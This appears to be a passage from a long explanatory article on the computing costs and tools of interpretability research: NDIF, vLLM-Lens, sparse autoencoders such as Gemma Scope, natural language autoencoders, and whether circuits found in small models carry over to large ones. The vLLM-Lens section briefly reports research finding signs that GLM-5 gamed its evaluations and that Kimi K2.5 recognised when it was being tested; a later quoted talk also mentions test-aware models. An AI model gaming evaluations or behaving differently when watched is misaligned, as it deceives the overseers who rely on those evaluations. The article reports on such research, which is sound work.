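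They also tested Petals, which spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. It matched NDIF's speed when they only wanted the model's final activations. It was much slower for patching because it had to send activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then send them back, whereas NDIF changes them on the server.

### Who can use NDIF, and for what

In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. According to HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF had committed $6.19 million of this by August 2025, up from an initial $1.61 million, and the award ends on 30 April 2028. Over four years, the grant averages about $2.25 million a year, which also has to cover software and a national training programme. NDIF uses GPUs that belong to Delta, a University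 of Illinois computing cluster that NSF also supports.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* reports that by mid-2026 NDIF was using 32 of those GPUs, with eight H200s in one server and 24 older A40s in six others. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the eight hold 1,128 GB, enough for Llama 405B. The service listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which presumably means loaded and ready. It listed Llama 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm", perhaps because the H200 server cannot hold both at once. DeepSeek R1 needs 671 GB even at one byte per parameter.

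Researchers can request models outside NDIF's fixed list through a system that NDIF (2025) invited users to test in autumn 2025. NDIF aimed to eventually offer any model on Hugging Face. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator among the models NDIF now offers.

Use of the service is harder to measure. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight, and more than 1,200 members in its online chat group. But researchers can use NNsight without contacting NDIF's server, and chat group members may not use the service. Neither number measures how many experiments NDIF runs or how long users wait.

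Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded machines to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can install the software but need their own hardware to run it. NDIF also cannot offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could run the same system on their own servers without revealing their models' parameters. That would require the companies' cooperation, and outsiders mostly depend on private arrangements for such access.

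### Faster tools for the largest models

With a newer tool, experiments on very large models can be inexpensive once the hardware and software are in place. Companies and researchers often run language models on vLLM, an engine that processes many requests together. vLLM is much faster than Hugging Face's standard code but offers no easy way to read activations. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) introduces a plug-in that provides one, published in the UK AI Security Institute's code repository.

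*vLLM-Lens*'s developers tested it by generating 1,000 responses with a 30-billion-parameter model while saving one layer's activations. It was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's code, 11 times as fast as NNsight's own vLLM version and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers had tuned it on the same computing cluster, which may have favoured it. A forthcoming version of NNsight matched its speed on one GPU, though NNsight took nearly twice as long on four.

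The developers also tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters. The evaluation took four and a half minutes on four servers with four H100s each, which is 1.2 GPU-hours, or about $3 at the price assumed above. Those sixteen GPUs have 1,280 GB of memory, so the model must have been quantised. The same test on a 27-billion-parameter model took two minutes on two GPUs.

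vLLM-Lens trades flexibility for speed. It works only on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. That is enough for probes and for steering a model by adding a direction to its activations, but not for finding the 26 attention heads in the name-prediction circuit. For that, the developers would recommend NNsight or TransformerLens.

They also had a scientific reason to want large models. They cite 2026 work by Read and others, who found signs that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, was gaming its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 could recognise when it was being evaluated. Read's team did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. If that holds up, researchers could not have explained the behaviour by studying GPT-2.

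### Reusing other people's results

Researchers can also save compute by sharing what they have already made. SAELens is a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders (SAEs). TransformerLens briefly had its own code for this, but Meyer removed it from version 2 and sent users to SAELens. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a feature that an SAE has found, read the passages that activate it, and see how a model's output changes when they strengthen that feature. A student can do this without a GPU, provided that someone else has paid to train the SAE.

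The circuit-tracer library traces how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. It uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs and approximate a layer's computation with a small number of active features. Users can change a feature to test whether it has the predicted effect. The library can run on either TransformerLens or NNsight, according to its release notes, so improvements to those libraries also help its users.

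### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because they believed that interpretability researchers were studying models far behind the best available. To check, they took the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field by Ferrando and others, and kept 184 papers. They excluded anything published before 2019, surveys, tutorials, software reports, model descriptions and papers without experiments on a model, as well as papers that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models other than transformers.

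For each paper, they noted the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent. They took the scores from two public leaderboards and averaged them when a model appeared on both. When an older model had no score, they used the score of models of a similar size.

Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied no model that scored 40 percent or more. A few used models that scored at least 70 percent. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released language model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the interpretability papers. By 2024, it had 10.3 times as many.

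Some of the choices behind these numbers make the gap look smaller than it was. A paper that mostly studied GPT-2 but included one experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model counts as a study of the larger model. Leaving out custom models also removes the smallest networks, toy models such as the modular-addition transformer. On the other hand, all the papers came from one survey's reference list, which may over-represent well-known work on older models. Papers also take months to write and publish, so some from 2023 would have used the best model available when the work began.

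The survey is consistent with the idea that cost keeps researchers away from large models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cautiously suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. But hardware cannot explain all of it, because Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60 percent on MMLU and needs only 14 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Researchers with one good GPU could have moved to it from a model that did little better than guessing, but many evidently did not. Poor software support may have deterred some of them, since they had to wait for somebody to add each new architecture to TransformerLens.

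Others will have had scientific reasons to stay with a small model. Wang and colleagues could search GPT-2 small's 144 heads thoroughly, whereas Llama 405B has more than a hundred times as many. Later researchers can check their methods against the circuit Wang's team found, but most large models have no comparable reference. Some experiments also require training the same network dozens of times. The survey recorded what people studied but not why, so its results don't distinguish those who chose a small model from those who lacked the resources for a larger one.

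The figures are also getting old. The NDIF team still used the same 184 papers in a 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, although models and tools had changed a great deal since 2024. Without a newer count, it is unclear whether free access to Llama 405B has led many researchers to study larger models.

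## Gemma Scope and Claude 3 Sonnet: the cost of sparse autoencoders at scale

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that people browse for free on Neuronpedia take a lot of compute to train. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one on GPT-4. Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 on its open-weight Gemma 2 models and released them for free as Gemma Scope. That project used over a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its largest language model of 2020.

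### More features than dimensions

SAEs are meant to undo superposition, in which a model has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap slightly. Between its layers, Gemma 2 9B encodes each token as a list of 3,584 numbers, which is too few to give a separate dimension to every country, famous person and programming language it has learned to represent.

Only 3,584 directions in that space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. If one feature is active with strength 1, a measurement along another feature's direction will be off by about 0.017. Errors from many active features partly cancel, so 100 active features produce a total error of about 0.17, which is tolerable. With 3,600 active features, the error would reach 1, and nobody could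 tell an active feature from an inactive one.

Superposition works only if few features are active at once. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses a feature for relativity when the text is about Einstein but not when it is about omelettes.

Some features may not be single directions. The modular-addition network from the earlier section placed numbers on circles, and each circle takes up two directions. An SAE breaks activations into single directions, so it may split a circle into many separate features or miss the structure.

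### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the release, write them like this:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is one activation from the language model, such as the 3,584 numbers for one token. The encoder multiplies x by a large table of learned parameters, W_enc, and adds a learned offset, b_enc. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero, which gives f(x), a list of feature strengths much longer than x. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the products to get x̂, which should be close to x.

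During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the number of active features multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could make good copies by mixing thousands of meaningless directions. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

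Research teams enforce sparsity in different ways. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). This is easier to optimise, but it also pushes every strength towards zero (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, described in the latter paper, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. In Gemma Scope, each feature has its own learned threshold, and any strength below it becomes zero.

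Researchers don't specify which features an SAE should find, so they work out what each one represents afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most. One Gemma Scope feature is active on "cats" and "dogs" in a sentence about heavy rain, on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and in other idioms.

### Where the cost comes from

Training an SAE on Gemma 2 9B starts with running the model over text. Gemma Scope's smallest SAEs, with about 16,000 features, needed 4 billion tokens. The largest, with a million features, needed 16 billion, and the others needed 8 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, a run over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. At the speed assumed for Llama 405B in the previous section, that is 100 GPU-hours, or $250. A single run yields activations from every layer.

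The activations take up a lot of space. At two bytes per number, one site (a single place in the model) would produce 57 TB. Lieberum and colleagues stored their numbers at 32-bit precision, which takes four bytes:

3,584 numbers × 4 bytes × 8,000,000,000 tokens ≈ 115 TB

This agrees with the paper's own figure of about 100 tebibytes, or 110 TB. Gemma Scope includes SAEs for three sites in each of the model's 42 layers: the output of the attention heads, the output of the neurons and the residual stream. These 126 sites need roughly 14.5 petabytes (PB). The same sites in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token, add nearly 6 PB. Longer training runs, some SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter model and spare tokens brought the total to about 22.5 PB.

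Lieberum and colleagues kept all of these activations because they expected to train on them many times. By their calculation, storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, but it may not for anyone who rents storage. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly the list price of cloud storage, storing one site's activations costs $2,300 a month, while running the model again costs about $250. A small group would probably do better to generate activations as it needs them.

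Training SAEs also takes compute. An SAE with 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B has two tables of 3,584 × 131,072 numbers each, or about 940 million parameters in total. A million-feature SAE has 7.5 billion, nearly as many as Gemma 2 9B itself. Google DeepMind's optimised code processed a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,072-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight of its TPU v3 chips. Eight billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, so the full run takes about a day. The chips sit idle unless they receive activations at 1.3 GB a second. To reduce the load on the disks, the team built servers that read each activation once and passed it to several training jobs.

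Many university groups can afford one day on eight chips. The cost grows because researchers want an SAE for every site, in more than one size and at several levels of sparsity, since nobody knows the best λ in advance. Gemma Scope has just over 400 combinations of site and size, with about five levels of sparsity for each. If the 131,072-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B followed that average, they alone would have taken one eight-chip machine 21 months to train.

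A fifth of GPT-3's training compute is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual estimate, more than a billion times the compute used for the patching sweep over GPT-2 small. On rented GPUs, this would cost a little over $100,000 at the speed and price assumed earlier, and more at 32-bit precision, which is slower. Storing 22.5 PB at list price would cost $450,000 a month. Google will have paid much less for its own disks, but an outside group that copied the project step by step could easily spend more on storage than on computation.

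### Labelling the features

Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million unlabelled features, many of them near-duplicates. People cannot read examples for all of them, so researchers use language models to label them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, then writes an explanation. Given that explanation and a shuffled set of passages, the model must then pick out the ones that activate the feature. If labelling one feature takes 2,000 tokens, labelling 30 million takes 60 billion, several times the amount of text used to train any of the sparse autoencoders.

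Cheap tests can miss bad explanations of what a feature responds to. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it responds to every "stop" scored well on an earlier automatic test, which mostly measured whether an explanation covered the cases where a feature is active. To catch explanations that are too broad, researchers have to test them on many passages where the feature is inactive. Using GPT-4 for this was so expensive that the team used a much simpler pattern-matching method instead.

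Even with labels, finding the features that matter for a particular answer takes further computation. A 2026 reissue of Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* includes the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet correctly completes with "Sacramento". The researchers switched off each active feature in turn. The five with the largest effect on the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, all concepts a person might use to reach the answer.

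Looking only at the most active features would not have revealed this, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. But switching off each feature at each position requires a separate run of the model, so a 15-token prompt with up to 300 active features per token could need 4,500 runs. The team therefore often narrowed down the candidates with a linear estimate of each feature's effect, which takes less compute. The estimate identified eight of the ten features with the strongest effects, while ranking by activity identified three. The paper calls the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the same method found nothing interesting.

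### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Eight months before the Sonnet paper, Anthropic had extracted features from a one-layer model. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, partly because of the cost. To limit the cost, Templeton and colleagues studied only the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they trained three SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

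One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Others responded to insecure code, flattery and deception. The researchers cautioned that a feature for lying does not show that the model lies.

In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. But much of the compute was wasted. About 65 percent of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE were "dead", meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them, which left about 12 million usable features.

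OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had 16 million features, of which only 7 percent were dead, so the smaller dictionary yielded more live features. Gao and colleagues attribute the low share of dead features to two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of the features died in their tests.

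Both companies looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict how results improve with compute. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE's training loss fell roughly as a power law, so each further improvement of the same proportion required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Compute depends on the number of features times the number of training steps. In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE with n features grew as n^0.65, so the compute grows as:

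n × n^0.65 = n^1.65

Training an SAE with ten times as many features would take about 45 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect the n^0.65 trend to break eventually, because each feature would otherwise be trained on less and less data. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error.

It isn't clear how far SAEs need to be scaled. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet. With their methods, finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model did. But there may be no fixed number of features to find. When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, some features split into more specific ones, and Lieberum and colleagues say it is unclear whether this makes SAEs more or less useful.

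The missing features matter to the model. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream activations at one layer with their SAE's copies and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on the conventional scale, where deleting the activations scores zero. But with the copies in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. The compute comparison is more informative, because deleting the activations does so much damage that even a poor copy scores well on the conventional scale.

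OpenAI's later SAE for GPT-4o, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), has 2.1 million features, an eighth as many as its GPT-4 SAE, but was trained on 136 billion tokens, more than three times as many.

### Engineers

The people who trained these SAEs spent much of their time on data processing. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains two of the problems.

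Activations from the same document resemble each other, and an SAE trained on them in order can learn false patterns, so Anthropic's team has to shuffle them first. This was easy while the data fit on one GPU. As the dataset grew, the team split the work among several jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out part of the shuffled result. By the time Anthropic was studying its one-layer model, the dataset had reached 100 TB (100 billion activations of about 1 KB each), and shuffling took days because every job had to read all of it.

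The replacement works like sorting a warehouse of playing cards into boxes:

1. Each job reads a different slice of the data, so that together they read it only once.
2. It shuffles its slice and deals the result into 100 files.
3. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files the second hundredth, and so on.
4. Each hundredth still needs shuffling. If it fits into one machine's memory, the machine shuffles it. Otherwise the jobs repeat the procedure on it.

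Every round makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller, so a few rounds can handle petabytes.

The second problem was producing the pages that show researchers examples of each feature. For each of millions of features, the team wanted the most strongly activating tokens out of 100 million, a random sample of weaker ones, and the feature's activity on the surrounding words. Finding the tokens was easy to divide among machines. Collecting the activity on surrounding words was harder because each feature's examples are scattered across the dataset, so each job had to search far more data than it needed. The team added a preliminary step that reads the data in order and copies the relevant activations into a separate file for each group of features.

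Neither task requires theory of neural networks. Anthropic notes that shuffling at this scale is not a new problem, and its engineers adapted a method from the blog of Jane Street, a trading firm. But the researchers could not run larger experiments until someone had solved it. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members and was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers. It expected engineering to be "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress. The post is a recruitment advertisement, so Anthropic had a reason to stress the shortage, but seeking at least seven more people for a team of 18 suggests that the need was real.

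At Google DeepMind, the same people did both the research and the engineering. Tom Lieberum led the writing of the Gemma Scope report and also the work to speed up training and data loading. The second release reused the code, so much of that effort did not have to be repeated. It lists six authors, compared with ten for the first, and Callum McDougall did most of the work. Author lists are a rough guide to labour, but these suggest that a team has to build most of this infrastructure only once.

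### One laboratory pays, and chooses the models

Google's Hugging Face page *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* shows how to load a trained SAE with a few lines of code. A 131,072-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B takes up less than 2 GB at two bytes per parameter, a precision at which Lieberum and colleagues found almost no loss of quality. A student whose GPU can run the language model can usually run the SAE as well. Because Google DeepMind has already paid for the training, hundreds of groups can use the SAEs without training their own.

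Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they released the Gemma Scope SAEs because high training costs were limiting research outside industry and because SAEs for closed models were hard for others to build on. OpenAI, for instance, published its code, SAEs for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing GPT-4's features, but outsiders cannot change a GPT-4 feature and see how the model responds. Anthropic did not disclose how many parameters Claude 3 Sonnet has.

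Free SAEs also encourage outside researchers to study the models they were trained on. In 2024, that meant Gemma 2, where the free SAEs covered every layer of the two smaller models but only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. An SAE works only for the model whose activations it was trained on, or for close relatives. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B did almost as well on the chat version as SAEs trained on the chat version itself, judged by the effect on the model's predictions. But Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025, needed new SAEs. Outside researchers who wanted a comprehensive set had to wait until December or pay to train one themselves.

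Users are also limited by the data the SAEs were trained on. Gemma Scope's SAEs reconstructed activations worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. A researcher studying how Gemma handles Finnish would have a poorer tool than one studying English, and couldn't fix it without retraining the SAEs.

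Gemma Scope 2, released in December, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) calls it the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with full coverage | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| SAEs | Over 2,000 | About 4,500, plus extra sizes at selected layers |
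| Activations stored | 22.5 PB | 110 PB |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The figure of 4,500 comes from multiplying out the settings listed in the release. The five models have a total of 188 layers, with three sites per layer, and each site has SAEs of two sizes at two levels of sparsity, for both the base and chat versions. Outsiders have already started to build on the release. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) takes its SAEs from *Gemma Scope 2*.

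SAEs still require much more compute than probes, which researchers can train in minutes. Simpler methods have since done better than SAEs on some practical tasks.

### Transcoders and natural language autoencoders

Gemma Scope 2 also contains transcoders for every layer. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, rather than reconstructing an activation. This makes it easier to trace how one feature leads to another. A single-layer transcoder takes about as much compute to train as an SAE of the same size.

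Cross-layer transcoders require far more computing resources. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one, so the transcoder needs a set of decoder parameters for each pair of feature layer and output layer. A 26-layer model has 351 pairs, and the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B has 1,953. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with code that skips inactive features, spread the parameters over many chips, and started training from finished single-layer models. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For the larger ones, they provided a less resource-intensive alternative called a "crosscoder", which covers four layers.

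Anthropic's newest method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of using a dictionary of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the outputs of SAEs still need interpreting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents an NLA built from two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as with an SAE.

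The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from. At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because it has never received such an activation as input. The researchers therefore trained both parts on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the NLA explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, raised this to between 60 and 80 percent. Progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as much training as the last.

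Anthropic used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. But the descriptions can be wrong. Given a text about a dynasty, for instance, an NLA may name a king the text never mentions. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other methods.

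An NLA needs no separate feature labelling, but it takes much more compute to use than an SAE. Writing a 200-token description with a 27-billion-parameter verbaliser takes about 10^13 FLOP. Encoding the same activation with one of Gemma Scope 2's 262,144-feature SAEs takes about 3 × 10^9 FLOP, several thousand times less. Training an NLA multiplies the compute needed per activation, because reinforcement learning requires several descriptions of each one.

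As with SAEs, most outsiders will use NLAs that somebody else has trained. Anthropic released its training code, along with trained NLAs for several open-weight models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a collaboration with Anthropic that lets people try them on Neuronpedia, along with more SAEs. Anthropic also continues to work on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes preliminary results on "turn-averaged" SAEs from researchers in its fellowship programme.

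## Chinchilla, Pythia and Claude: do findings in small models hold in large ones?

Loading Llama 405B or training SAEs for Gemma is worth the expense only if researchers cannot answer the same question by studying a smaller model. They disagree about how often a smaller model is enough.

Small models take little compute to run, and a researcher can test an idea on one in minutes. But the results only help explain large models if the two work in similar ways. Universality is the hypothesis that similar features and circuits turn up in many different networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review of the field, that universality, if true, "may allow for knowledge transfer from small, toy models" to the largest ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found enough consistency to suggest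 that it could "reduce the computational burden of interpretability research".

Critics doubt that methods developed on small models will work on large ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) objected that existing circuit analyses came from "small models far from the state of the art". Critics also point out that small models don't do many of the things that worry people. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that research on models that recognise when someone is testing them "only became possible very recently when we had much more capable models". Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand "risks widening" as models grow.

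The same people often do both kinds of work. Nanda worked out how a toy network does modular addition and also co-authored the Lieberum paper. However, the NDIF team's survey of 184 papers showed that the field leaned towards small models.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Tom Lieberum and six colleagues at Google DeepMind tried existing interpretability methods on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that the company never released. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each question lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to reply with a letter, so it must work out which answer is right and then find the letter beside it.

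Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do this. The researchers scored each model on whether it preferred the correct letter and, separately, on whether it preferred the text of the correct answer:

| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model contained slightly more knowledge than its letter choices showed, but it could not connect the answers to their labels. The researchers also wrote artificial questions that require no knowledge, only picking the option that matches a given word. Only the largest model beat chance on these, so the smaller ones had no working circuit to study.

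Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a block of neurons. The final scores are close to the sum of these components' outputs, so Lieberum and colleagues could measure each component's direct effect on the answer without rerunning the model 5,200 times. Across 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 neuron blocks supplied 80 percent of the positive effect. When the researchers copied these 45 components' activations from one question into another, the model mostly switched to the first question's correct letter.

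The computing was cheap. If each question is about 100 tokens long, running all 128 takes

2 × 70,000,000,000 × 12,800 ≈ 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP

or less than five seconds at the speed assumed earlier for one good GPU, ignoring the need to split the model across two. The labour and the access were harder to come by. János Kramár had to redesign code that his colleagues had written for small models, and the people who ran DeepMind's language models had to accommodate the changes. The paper calls finding and classifying components by hand "very labor intensive". Nobody outside the company could have done any of it.

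The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output. A head computes a list of numbers (a query) at the current position and another (a key) at each earlier position, and attends where they match. The researchers could reduce the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance. They guessed that these dimensions represented a label's place in a list, such as "second item", and changed the prompts to test this.

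Changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference, as the guess predicted. Replacing A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P should not have mattered either, but the three dimensions then recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads hardly contributed. The heads seem to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the usual four letters. The team also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched individually.

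The methods ran on Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, so its size did not prevent their use. The explanation they produced was partial, but so was the one for GPT-2 small, whose circuit failed its hardest test. It is therefore hard to say how much Chinchilla's size contributed to the gaps in its explanation.

Size may not explain why smaller models lacked the skill either. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that it appeared only at 70 billion parameters because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data. Mistral 7B, released two months after their paper, scored far above chance on the same benchmark. Researchers could then study how models choose a letter without needing a model that filled two GPUs.

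### The same algorithm across Pythia

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models that differ in little else. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia models for this purpose. It trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens of text and published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training.

Tigges and colleagues used four tasks that other researchers had analysed. One was the name-prediction task studied in GPT-2 small. In the others, the model had to choose "he" or "she" for a named person, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

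Patching every connection in every snapshot would have taken too long, so the team estimated each connection's importance from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to small changes. This takes the same number of runs whatever the model's size. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and left out the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion, because of the compute required.

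Name-mover heads appeared in all the models that learned the name task after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. Individual heads kept changing function afterwards. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began moving names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion, while others took its place. But the steps of the algorithm stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much of the relevant effect at each step ran through the expected heads. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that produce the final answer, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

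The details varied more. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, though the others did. Some heads that suppress the correct name in GPT-2 small suppress the wrong name in Pythia, so anyone who assumed they had the same effect in both would have got its sign wrong.

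This is the best evidence here that circuit findings carry over between models of different sizes, but Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do. Nearly all the models ended up equally good at them, though the 70-million-parameter one never learned to predict names. The researchers think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends. The range of sizes is also modest. The largest model whose circuits they studied is about 18 times the size of the smallest that learned to predict names, while Kimi K2.5 is over 350 times the size of that largest model.

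### What counts as the same circuit?

If the heads change but the algorithm doesn't, whether two models "share a circuit" depends on what has to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which a finding might carry over:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
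- **Position:** they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with the previous-token head that feeds it.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region among the model's parameters or activations.

Under this scheme, the Pythia name circuit carries over in function and development, and mostly in relations. A head need not have the same number in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

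Trott tested two of the five on previous-token heads, which attend to the word just before the current one. For each head h he computed

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head pays from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always looks back one word scores 1.

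He measured this in Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. EleutherAI had trained each size nine times from different random starting points, and he tested 16 snapshots of each run, 576 models in all, on a 2022 Mac laptop. In almost every case, the behaviour emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that ignored model size explained 95 percent of the variance in the strongest head's score. The heads' positions were less consistent, especially between sizes. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more sharply.

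The study measured where heads attend, which doesn't establish what the model uses them for, and its largest model is small even by the standards of this literature. But it repeated the observation over 36 training runs. Researchers cannot get that kind of evidence from a frontier model, since nobody trains one nine times to see what varies. Trott could run the analysis on a laptop because EleutherAI had already paid for the training.

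### Vision models did not become easier to interpret

Large models might even be easier to interpret, because a network with more neurons can represent fewer things with each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The oldest and smallest was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, which contains the car circuit that Olah described. The classifiers ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from 1 million to 400 million images.

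More than 1,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to predict what individual units respond to. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The participants gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

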